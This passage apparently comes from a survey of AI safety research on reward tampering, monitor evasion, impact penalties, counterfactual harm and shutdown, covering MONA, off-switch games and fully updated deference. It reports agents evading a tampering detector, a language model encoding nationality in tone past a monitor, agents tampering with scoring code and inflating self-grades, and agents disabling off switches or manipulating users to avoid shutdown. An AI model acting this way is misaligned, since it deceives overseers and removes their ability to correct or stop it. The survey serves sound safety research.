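Decoupled approval did as well as could be expected, since even the agent with a secure reward disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes. Most of the improvement, though, came from optimising only the rating of the next action, which both approval methods do. This alone cut tampering to 18%, because the agents no longer went out of their way to find the blocks, although they still pushed any they came across. In a second pair of agents, trained by Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

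Training an agent against a monitor risks teaching it to evade the monitor. The detector caught all the tampering by a standard agent that was new to it. But the agent trained against the detector learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without setting it off in 46% of episodes.

The proof assumes that the corruption is the same whatever the agent asks about. An action that raises only its own rating, such as persuading the supervisor that this action is good, breaks that assumption. The supervisor must also accurately rate actions she never sees carried out. The experiment replaced her with a network trained with access to the true rewards, which designers would not have in practice.

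### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, extend short-sighted training to language models. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent chooses action a_i in state s_i to maximise

r(s_i, a_i) + E[Σ_{j>i} γ^{j−i} r(s_j, a_j)],

where r is the reward at each step and γ is a discount on later rewards. MONA replaces the sum over the future with an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be:

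r_I(s_i, a_i) + r_A(s_i, a_i).

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look promising to the overseer. MONA cuts every path to reward that runs through later steps, rather than protecting one delicate variable. Farquhar and colleagues use the diagram to prove that the agent has no control incentive on later states or rewards. It can still have a control incentive on the present approval, so it may gain by making a bad action look good.

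They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both.

In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The first reward checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct tests that were trivially easy to pass. MONA got a lower measured reward, but its code did better on separate high-quality tests.

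In the second, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. It described a Welsh applicant, whom the data favoured, as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio", but wrote that an otherwise identical English applicant's expenses left "very little disposable income".

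A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality missed this. The researchers found it by intervening on nationality while leaving the rest of the application and the correct answer unchanged. The ordinary model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's barely changed. Penalising mentions of nationality probably hadn't trained the model to hide the information, because the same thing happened when the researchers accidentally rewarded those mentions.

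The third setting was a grid where an agent got a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so an agent could block the camera with one box and earn the reward twice. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, but the MONA agent did not.

MONA's protection disappears if the approval depends on what happens next. When approval in the loan task was calculated by passing each summary to a frozen copy of the model and scoring its decision, the agent learned to signal nationality to the copy. To avoid this, the overseer has to judge whether a plan looks good without seeing how it turns out.

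Such an overseer will also reject some good plans. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have found AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a mistake to human experts before it helped win a game of Go. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing code that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. Designers therefore have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge. The paper advises against using MONA on current systems because their cheating is probably still detectable and not yet very harmful.

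### Tampering by language models

That advice dates from January 2025, and agents have since become more capable of causing harm. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *CheatBench* that agents trained to maximise reward have accessed unauthorised information, tried to evade monitoring, and broken out of sandboxes (isolated test environments) to attack external systems. Their benchmark gives agents difficult assignments and opportunities to cheat in areas such as mathematical research and coding.

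Tampering with inputs also appears in simple tests. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converts a set of older grid problems into text. In one of them, an agent earns reward for tomatoes that appear to be watered, and one tile makes them all appear watered. GPT-5-mini scored 13.26 on the observed reward but only 3.41 on a hidden measure of real watering, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both. The prompts did not explain the task, so these scores don't show that GPT-5-mini meant to deceive anyone. In another grid, where the agent was meant to complete laps of a track, explaining the goal raised Qwen3-235B-Instruct's hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96. In other grids from the set, training smaller models directly on the observed reward widened the gap between observed and hidden reward.

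Developers can sometimes put the reward process out of the agent's reach. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026) tested agents on machine-learning engineering tasks in which they could edit the code that scored their work. The agents often tried to tamper with the scoring, and locking that code eliminated these attempts. Everitt and colleagues doubt that locks will keep working as agents become more capable, so they prefer to remove the incentive to tamper. Developers can combine the two approaches, and a lock is much easier to add to an existing system.

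Locking is harder when an agent's job is to improve its own software. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) studies agents that rewrite the code around their model and pass the changes on to later versions. A change that inflates the agent's scores can persist and build up over many rounds, but most benchmarks test for cheating on one task at a time.

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) directly tested the effect of removing the incentive. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do tasks and grade their own work. When the grades determined the reward, the models inflated them without becoming more accurate, especially on ambiguous tasks such as summarising. When the grades no longer affected the reward, the inflation shrank, but significant overconfidence remained. Africa and Ting warn that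 a model aware of its situation might inflate its grades even without a reward for doing so, for example to influence whether its developers deploy it.

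## Measuring side effects against what would otherwise have happened

An agent with no incentive to influence something can still influence it by accident. For example, a recommender with a path-specific objective can polarise its users as a side effect. An impact penalty lowers the agent's reward for causing such a change, whether or not it had an incentive to do so.

Suppose the recommender's score drops by β times the share of users it polarises beyond the 10% who would become polarised after the apolitical post. The political post polarises 60% of users, so it scores 0.60 − 0.5β, while the apolitical post scores 0.47. The recommender therefore switches to the apolitical post once β exceeds 0.26. Below that, it still polarises users despite the penalty. The penalty is the same whether polarising users is a way to get clicks or only a side effect. It would also discourage changes of opinion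 that users welcome.

Impact penalties can also help people stay in control. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) treats reward design as a repeated game in which designers watch the agent, notice mistakes and correct the reward function. A correction comes too late if a factory robot has already broken the equipment. But an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many goals will probably preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even if nobody has specified it yet.

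### Counting lost options

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) subtracts β × d(s; s′) from the reward at each step, where s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state, and d measures how far apart they are. With a suitable β, an agent crossing a room will walk around a vase, because breaking it saves only a little time, but an agent making an omelette will still break eggs, because the reward is large.

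The simplest d asks whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. It reaches its maximum after one irreversible act, so once the agent has broken one vase, breaking a hundred more costs nothing. Relative reachability fixes this by counting how many states the agent can no longer reach. Let R(x; y) be the largest expected value of γ^N that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps from x to y and γ is a discount factor. R is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. Then

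d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_y max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0),

where S is the set of all states. In one test, an agent had to push a box out of its way. Pushing it aside and pushing it into a corner were both irreversible, so the simple measure treated them alike and the agent chose the corner. Relative reachability made the corner more expensive, because it rules out more states.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), from Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions R_i. Let Q_i(s, a) be the most that the agent could earn under R_i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The agent maximises

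R(s, a) − λ × Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅).

The auxiliary goals can be random. Five were enough in small grid worlds, and *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) later showed that just one could prevent many side effects in a much larger game.

### Three baselines, three failures

Both penalties need a baseline. The following example uses made-up numbers and combines cases from Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper and *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020).

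A restaurant robot earns 10 points for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. To reach the belt, the robot has to open a door, and wind will then knock over and break a lamp unless the robot shuts the door. Meanwhile, a diner is about to eat a slice of cake. The robot loses 1 point for each of the three objects (cake, vase and lamp) whose final state differs from the baseline. This is the unscaled AUP penalty with three auxiliary goals, each of which is to have one of the objects intact at the end. The robot also loses 0.1 points for the effort of shutting the door, taking the cake or smashing the vase.

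We want the robot to save the vase, shut the door and leave the diner alone.

| Baseline | What the robot does | Its score | Score for what we want |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting state | Saves the vase, shuts the door and takes the diner's cake | 9.8 | 8.9 |
| A world in which it never acted | Saves the vase, shuts the door, then smashes the vase | 9.8 | 8.9 |
| A world in which it does nothing from this step on | Saves the vase and lets the lamp break | 8.0 | 6.9 |

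All three objects are intact in the starting state. Eating the cake would change that, so the robot loses 0.1 points by taking the cake but avoids losing 1. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

If the robot had never acted, the diner would have eaten the cake, the vase would have broken and the lamp would be standing. The saved vase now counts as a difference from this baseline, so the robot collects its 10 points and then smashes the vase to remove the difference. This behavior is called offsetting.

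The last baseline is recalculated at every step. It compares the predicted results of acting now with those of doing nothing now, assuming in both cases that the robot does nothing afterwards. The robot loses a point for opening the door, because the lamp will break, and another for saving the vase. But once the door is open, the broken lamp is part of the baseline, so the robot loses nothing by leaving the door open and would lose 1.1 points by shutting it. If the penalty counted only losses, the robot would lose 0.1 points by shutting the door and still gain nothing.

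Krakovna and colleagues observed the first two failures in trained agents. With the starting state as the baseline, both penalties led agents to take a sushi dish off a belt before a customer could eat it. With the never-acted baseline, most versions put a rescued vase back on the belt. These results favoured the step-by-step baseline, but the 2020 paper used the door example to argue for comparing with a default policy run from the beginning. It also gave a formal test for interference, which a method passes if no policy earns more from the side-effect term than the default policy does when the task reward is zero. Their method passes this test in deterministic environments.

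Offsetting remains a problem. One proposal is to keep rewarding the agent for every state in which the task remains complete, so that it has a reason not to undo its work. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that this also gives the agent a reason to avoid shutdown, because it keeps earning reward after finishing. They suggest using a causal graph to separate the effects of completing the task from everything else. The robot should then leave the vase alone, because the vase's survival is an effect of the task, but it may shut the door, which was open only as a means to complete the task.

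### Why gains count too

Relative reachability penalises an agent only for losing options, whereas AUP also penalises it for gaining them. Turner and colleagues justify penalising gains with a case in which the designers will switch the agent off unless it stops them. If the agent hides, it keeps abilities that it would have lost under the default, so a penalty on losses is zero, while a penalty on any change is large.

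This was tested in five small grids, where the agent could push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable an off switch, put a rescued vase back on a belt, or block a pallet on its way to someone.

| Agent | What it did wrong |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Cornered the crate, bumped into the person, disabled the switch |
| Relative reachability, never-acted baseline | Disabled the switch, put the vase back |
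| AUP, starting-state baseline | Disabled the switch, blocked the pallet |
| AUP, never-acted baseline | Put the vase back |
| AUP, step-by-step baseline, losses only | Disabled the switch |
| AUP, step-by-step baseline, gains and losses | Nothing |

The last agent needed a model of the future, because a version that compared only single steps disabled the switch. Doing nothing for one step still left it time to disable the switch at the next. In Turner and colleagues' example, with a discount factor of 0.996, the single-step comparison gives a penalty of 1, while a comparison with actually being shut down gives 250.

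Krakovna and colleagues also found that, with the never-acted baseline, agents disabled an off switch if the penalty counted only losses but left it alone if the penalty counted any change. This did not hold in another grid, where interruption froze the agent instead of ending the episode. They add that penalizing gains makes it harder for an agent to bring about changes that people want.

### When doing nothing is a bad comparison

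If a self-driving car does nothing on a winding road, it crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a step-by-step penalty would then not count coffee spilled in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. In response to the general worry that a default can have bad outcomes, they argued in 2020 that the baseline is meant to represent the default even if it is unsafe, and that the agent does not cause those outcomes. This answer is reasonable for a robot passing through a room, but poor for a system that is already driving a car.

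Lindner and colleagues raise three further problems:

- In a chaotic environment, even ordinary movements eventually change the weather. A strong penalty then stops the agent from doing anything, and a weak one may not prevent real damage. The problem gets worse as the agent gets better at predicting consequences.
- A penalty on the mass of waste from a chemical plant treats oxygen and poison alike. To tell them apart, designers have to specify which changes are bad, and avoiding that work was a main attraction of the method.
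- Designers often start with a heavy penalty and reduce it until the agent does something useful. The next reduction may take the agent straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour.

For the first problem, they suggested comparing the probabilities of outcomes, averaged over all other disturbances, instead of comparing two exact histories. They knew of no implementation of this.

### Counterfactual harm

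Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, count only changes that leave a person worse off than she would have been under a default action ā. If the agent took action a in context x and the outcome was y, the harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ_y* P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)),

where U is the person's utility and y* ranges over the outcomes that the default might have produced. Benefit is the same formula with the two utilities swapped. The calculation follows the same three steps as the sprinkler example.

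Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the rest. The default is no treatment, and survival has a utility of 1.

| | Patients who recover | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0.3 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Benefit minus harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default, and this gain is 0.3 for both treatments. An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between them. Richens and colleagues instead maximise U − λh, where U is utility and h is harm, which favours treatment 1 for any positive λ.

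Penalising risk has a different effect from penalising harm. In another example, an assistant manages an uncertain investment and can add a guaranteed $10 to the return. An agent that penalises variance never takes this option, however large the penalty. It shrinks or cancels the investment instead, because it treats market losses as if it had caused them. An agent that penalises harm never reduces the expected return.

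The idea made a practical difference in a model of the drug aripiprazole fitted to trial data. Compared with the most effective dose, a lower dose reduced expected harm by 90% but reduced the treatment effect by only 2%.

Richens and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, if an objective is based only on contexts, actions and outcomes, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make a needlessly harmful policy optimal. This holds even if the agent retrains after the change. The theorem doesn't show how likely such a change is.

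Measuring harm requires more than a trial. In the example, 20% of patients die under each treatment, so trials of the two would look identical. Those results are compatible with any harm from 0 to 0.2. The figure of 0.1 for treatment 2 assumes that the patients it kills would have been as likely as other patients to survive untreated.

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show that minimising harm can also lead to a circular ranking of treatments. Their example has three options for latent tuberculosis, with outcomes ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

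| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths, 6 for the rest |

In one example, strong antibiotics leave at least half of patients better off than no treatment, and weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones, yet weak antibiotics leave at least two thirds worse off than no treatment. If we prefer one option to another whenever it leaves at least half of patients better off, our preferences form a circle. Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing expected utilities instead, which can't produce a circle and which trials can estimate. If each outcome's utility equals its rank, all three options have an expected utility of 3.5.

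Their rule counts how many patients are worse off, not by how much, and changes the default with each comparison. Richens and colleagues' formula avoids the circle if the default stays fixed, because every option then gets a single score. But the default action causes no harm by definition, so if the default is no treatment, a doctor who withholds a cure harms nobody. Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo as the default when judging a drug, and standard clinical practice when judging a doctor's negligence. Expected utility needs no default, but it can't express the preference for treatment 1.

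### Language-model agents

Few researchers have tested impact penalties on language-model agents, although side effects are common. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal. Many of these changes came from ambiguous requests, such as forwarding an email when two had the same subject, where the agent should have asked first. Without the ambiguous tasks, the rate among successful runs was 4.1%. Adding a confirmation policy to the prompt reduced unauthorised changes by 52% to 71% in three models, but lowered their success rates by 13 to 17 percentage points. The benchmark compares an agent's changes with what the user authorised, so it needs no counterfactual baseline, but someone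 has to specify the permissions for each task.

According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), most research on risky actions by such agents has focused on evaluation. Some systems, however, intervene while the agent is running. For example, *POLAR* (2026) scores whether other tools could reverse or compensate for an agent's action, and blocks actions that are hard to undo. This resembles a reachability penalty but relies on annotations of which tools undo which.

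The closest test of an AUP-style penalty comes from Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They replace attainable utilities with scores from several overseers, q_i, and choose the action that maximises

U(s, a) − λ Σ_i |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|,

where a₀ is a cautious baseline action. After each step, λ rises if the agent did something wrong and falls slightly if it did not, which steers the long-run rate of violations towards a chosen target.

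In a text adventure game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the actions, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them for problems such as harm and dishonesty.

| Setting | Violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |

The looser target cut violations by about 40% without lowering the reward, but the stricter one lowered the reward by over a quarter. Violations also stayed close to their targets in an experiment with coding agents.

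The game made the baseline unusually easy to choose. It had no option to do nothing, so Overman and Bayati used the available action with the fewest violations, as counted by separate calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Agents in real use rarely have a list of possible actions with violation counts. The method also needs feedback on violations to adjust λ, and Overman and Bayati say it is less suited to very rare catastrophes, where even one violation may be unacceptable.

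## What human control of shutdown requires, and when uncertainty supplies it

An impact penalty can keep an agent from disabling its off switch, but a working switch protects people only if somebody presses it in time and the system then stops. A chatbot trained to keep its user talking could shape the conversation so that she never asks it to stop, or it could respond to her request by opening a new chat window and continuing. *Human Control* states the requirements for ruling out both behaviors as conditions on a causal model. An agent might meet some of these conditions of its own accord if it had a reason to let people decide, and one proposed reason is uncertainty about what they want.

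### The shutdown problem

Carey and Everitt define a shutdown problem as a structural causal influence model that contains the path

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U.

- D₁ is what the agent does before the human decides.
- H is her request, with H = 0 meaning "shut down".
- D₂ is how the agent responds.
- S is whether the system has in fact shut down, with S = 0 meaning that it has.
- U is her utility, on a scale where zero is neutral. A policy is beneficial if its expected utility is at least zero.

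D₂ and S are separate because an agent may be willing to stop but unable to. If it has created other agents that ignore the order, S is not 0 until they have stopped too. The model can also represent a human who pulls the plug, in which case her request shuts the system down whatever the agent decides. The model contains only one request, but a longer interaction can be treated as a series of such problems, one for each moment when the agent could stop.

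In the chatbot example, the user either values the conversation (L = 1) or would be better off without it (L = 0), with equal probability. The chatbot first chooses whether to manipulate her. She asks it to continue exactly when she values the conversation, unless it manipulates her, in which case she asks for the opposite. The chatbot then continues (S = 1) or stops (S = 0). Her utility is S × (2L − 1), which is +1 if the chatbot continues a conversation she values, −1 if it continues one she doesn't, and 0 if it stops.

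### Obedience, vigilance and caution

A policy is obedient if P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, meaning that it would be certain to shut down if an intervention set H to 0, the value for a shutdown request. Carey and Everitt call the weaker property, which covers only requests that actually occur, obedience on distribution. A chatbot that always talks its user out of asking for shutdown has this weaker property, because it never ignores a request, but it might not shut down if a request arrived anyway.

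The human is vigilant if she asks for shutdown whenever, given what she knows, her expected utility is lower under the agent's policy than it would be if the system shut down:

E[U | what she knows] < E[U_{S=0} | what she knows] ⟹ H = 0.

She may also ask when she doesn't need to. The comparison uses what the agent will actually do, including how it will respond to her.

These two conditions still allow an agent to make itself indispensable. If an agent has taken over a hospital's equipment and patients would die if it shut down, a vigilant human won't ask it to stop. A policy is cautious if E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0, meaning that shutting the system down does no harm on average.

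A policy is shutdown instructable if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant. Carey and Everitt prove that every such policy is beneficial:

1. Divide the situations in which the human might find herself into those where shutdown would be better for her in expectation and all the others.
2. In the first group she asks for shutdown, because she is vigilant, and the system shuts down, because it is obedient. Her utility is then whatever shutdown gives her.
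3. In the second group, the agent's policy is at least as good for her as shutdown, by definition.
4. Overall, the policy does at least as well as always shutting down, so E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}].
5. By caution, E[U_{S=0}] is at least zero.

Instructability is a property of an agent and a particular human together. It concerns behaviour, whereas corrigibility as Soares and colleagues describe it is partly about what the agent tries to do. Instructability is therefore easier to test, because testing it doesn't require looking inside the agent. But an instructable agent can still manipulate its user in ways that have nothing to do with shutdown. For example, it could cure cancer while manipulating its user into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant user would still let it run because the cure outweighs the manipulation.

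### Serving people without leaving them in control

An agent could also shut down at the right times without listening to anyone. Carey and Everitt call a policy shutdown aligned if it shuts down in every situation where shutdown would be better for the human, given what she knows, whether or not she asks. A policy that is both shutdown aligned and cautious is also guaranteed to benefit the human, by almost the same proof. A practical advantage is that nobody has to supervise the agent all the time. Every instructable policy is shutdown aligned, but the chatbot example shows that a shutdown-aligned policy need not be instructable.

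| Chatbot's policy | Expected utility | Obedient? | User vigilant? | Aligned? | Expected utility if manipulation doesn't work on her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't manipulate, then obey | 0.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.5 |
| Manipulate, then obey | −0.5 | Yes | No | No | 0.5 |
| Manipulate, then do the opposite of what she asks | 0.5 | No | Yes | Yes | −0.5 |

Under the third policy, the chatbot reverses her request twice, first by manipulating her and then by disobeying her. It therefore stops exactly when she would be better off without it, and she does as well as under the first policy. She also counts as vigilant, because the chatbot's disobedience keeps her mistaken requests from doing harm. But if the manipulation fails and she asks for what she wants, the chatbot does the opposite and her expected utility falls to −0.5.

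Alexander Turner's test for this kind of failure, non-obstruction, is whether people would still be well served if they changed their minds. Formally, a policy is non-obstructive with respect to a set of changes in the human's values and behaviour if, after each change, it still does at least as well for her as shutdown. Carey and Everitt also consider a user who comes to care only about being obeyed. The third policy disobeys her every time, so it scores −1, while shutting down would score 0.

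Their main theorem is that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that leaves a vigilant human vigilant. For one direction, suppose the policy is obedient and ensures vigilance. Changing the human's values or habits can't make the policy disobedient, because obedience concerns what follows when H is set from outside, and the human is still vigilant by assumption. Steps 1 to 4 of the earlier proof then show that the policy does at least as well as shutdown.

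Conversely, suppose the policy would sometimes disobey. Then there is a possible human who asks for shutdown in one of those cases and for whom disobedience is arbitrarily harmful, so the policy does worse for her than shutdown. If the human sometimes fails to ask for shutdown when she should, we can similarly make continuing arbitrarily harmful in those cases. The conditions require probability one because even a rare lapse could be disastrous for some possible human.

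Non-obstruction does not require caution. An agent that has made itself indispensable still does better than shutdown, because shutdown has become so bad.

### Conditions that mention the human's utility

*Human Control* offers an algorithm that maximises any given reward subject to the three conditions, whenever some policy satisfies them. But vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function, so the designer would have to write that function into the constraints. People want a corrigible agent because they expect to get that function wrong, and anyone who could write it correctly could have the agent maximise it directly.

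The conditions don't require the human to know the whole function. She can still be vigilant if she asks for shutdown too often, so she only has to recognise a set of situations that includes all the bad ones. Someone who knows nothing can be vigilant by always asking for shutdown, although her agent will then be useless. With better information, she can ask less often and still be vigilant.

Carey and Everitt suggest several ways to come close without full knowledge of her values. AI advisers could debate a plan in front of her, the agent could learn to describe the consequences of its plans, and interpretability tools could detect lying. They suggest impact penalties for caution. They expect that some existing methods will not guarantee vigilance, and they leave open how close an approximation needs to be.

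The definition of obedience doesn't depend on the human's utility, but it does require a definition of shutdown. Cutting the power is enough to shut down a chess program. An agent that runs an electricity network can't safely stop at once, and if an agent has handed its work to others, ending its own program isn't enough to shut it down.

Uncertainty might supply some of what is missing. Carey and Everitt prove that a cautious, aligned agent must keep the human vigilant and obey her shutdown requests if three conditions hold. The agent controls whether it shuts down, it doesn't always shut down, and it can never rule out that shutdown is better when she has requested it or has stopped being vigilant. Such an agent can't tell for itself when to shut down, so it has to rely on her requests.

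### The off-switch game

Stuart Russell's group at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed building agents with this uncertainty. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the human and the agent share a goal that only the human knows. The agent starts with a probability distribution over possible goals and updates it based on what the human does. The broader class of such games is called assistance games.

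*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the idea to a single decision. A robot is considering an action, and the human knows the action's value to her, U_a, but the robot does not. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of zero, or tell her its plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the robot thinks that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

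- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting for a human who always decides correctly is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot waits because it can learn whether the action is good from whether the human allows it or switches the robot off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot doesn't value the switch itself. If lightning were as likely to hit the switch as the human is to press it, but struck regardless of the action's value, waiting would never beat the best alternative.

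People make mistakes, though. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, derive the value of waiting for any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human error. If the human decides wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

This exceeds the 2 points from acting at once only if e is below 0.4. Now let the robot become more confident.

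| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | The robot waits if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 − 10e | e < 0.4 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10e | e < 0.01 |

With equal stakes on both sides, the robot waits only if the human errs less often than the robot would by acting on its best guess. A larger possible loss makes waiting worthwhile at higher human error rates. If the bad outcome in the second row is a loss of 500 instead of 10, acting is worth 4.9 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 14.9e, so the robot waits as long as the human's error rate e is below about 34%.

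The original paper assumes that people err less when more is at stake. The human lets the robot act with probability π(U_a) = 1/(1 + e^(−U_a/β)), where e is now the base of natural logarithms and a larger β means a less reliable human. If the robot's belief about U_a is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U_a)] − |μ| P(C).

Here π′ is how quickly her willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty, and the second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a robot that learns preferences statistically. Such a robot never disables the switch if the human is rational. If she is fallible, it leaves the switch alone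 only if it is uncertain, and uncertainty may not be enough.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that gets a noisy signal of the human's preferences. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty made it wait more but achieve less, and this loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from, because it was then more likely to propose the wrong one.

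### Obedience declines as the agent learns

The calculation above covers one decision. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a long series of orders from someone whose preferences it is trying to infer. The paper proves that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. A rational human's latest order is optimal under every set of preferences that the robot still considers possible, so the robot gains nothing by disobeying. With a fallible human, the robot can combine the evidence from many orders and work out which ones are mistakes.

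In the simulations, the robot chose among ten actions with ten relevant features. It obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were optimal. The more irrational the human was, the more she eventually gained from a disobedient robot, although the robot took longer to learn from her.

Whether this is a failure depends on what people want from the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that when an autonomous car is driving a toddler to preschool, it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. But an agent that disobeys people only when it calculates that they are wrong has control over them, even when it is right. The user whose chatbot always does the opposite of what she asks is in this situation.

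The calculations may also be wrong. Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model omits something the human cares about obeys less than it should, and can do worse than one that obeys blindly. Adding irrelevant features to the model makes the robot obey more, and it still does better than a blindly obedient one. They therefore recommend erring towards including more features. They also recommend a simpler way of estimating the human's preferences, which is to choose those that make her orders most probable. A robot using this estimate is at least as likely to follow her first order as a robot using any other, and misjudging how rational she is doesn't change what it does. If the estimate would still often lead it to disobey early orders, that suggests its model is missing something.

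### When the agent has nothing left to learn

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's main objection to the Berkeley approach is what it calls the problem of fully updated deference. An agent that defers only to gain information stops deferring once it has all the information it can use. In the off-switch game, raising the robot's confidence from 0.6 to 0.99 reduced the human error rate it would tolerate from 40% to 1%, and at complete certainty it would tolerate no errors.

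Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem using the example of an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It doesn't know which colour that is, so it has a reason to find out. But it couldn't learn from any answer about colours that people don't want the paperclips, so it has no reason to let them switch it off.

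The robot may have reason to disable its off switch even while it is uncertain about what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the human's decision is the only source of information about her preferences. With other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. Suppose it could determine the action's value by reading her private messages, with no loss of payoff. Disabling the switch and reading them is then worth 6, compared with 6 − 10e for waiting, so the robot prefers to disable the switch if she ever makes mistakes.

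Defenders of assistance games can reply that nobody needs to switch off an agent that has learned what people really want, because it will act accordingly. This is reasonable if the possibilities the agent considered from the start included what people really want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* examines what happens if they did not.

In that paper's example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. With probability 10%, a programming error has flipped a sign, and the robot calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ. It then takes the risky action whatever she tells it, because both 2 and 54 are more than 1. If θ is 1, she loses 50 points. The error and θ = 1 occur together with probability 5%, which lowers her expected score by 2.5. Since she can never get more than 2 points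 otherwise, her expected score is negative whatever she does.

| Robot | Best the human can do |
|---|---|
| No off switch | Negative |
| Decides for itself whether to obey a shutdown order | Negative |
| Programmed to shut down when told to | At least 0.9 |
| Programmed to shut down, but able to avoid the states where it can receive the order | Negative |

The faulty robot ignores an optional shutdown order for the same reason it ignores her other advice. It is uncertain about θ, but shutting down looks worse to it under both values. If the robot is programmed to obey shutdown orders, she can ask for the safe action and then order a shutdown if the robot has taken the risky one. This gives her 1 point in the 90% of cases where the robot works and 0 in the rest. But the faulty robot expects to lose by being shut down, so it will avoid the switch if it can.

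The theorems about obedience don't cover this robot, because they assume its beliefs are correct given the evidence. More evidence about θ doesn't help, since the mistake is in how the robot uses θ. Carey argues that a designer relying on uncertainty alone would have to make the agent uncertain about everything that could matter, which is computationally intractable. A check for missing features, like the one Milli and colleagues propose, protects only against the errors it can detect.

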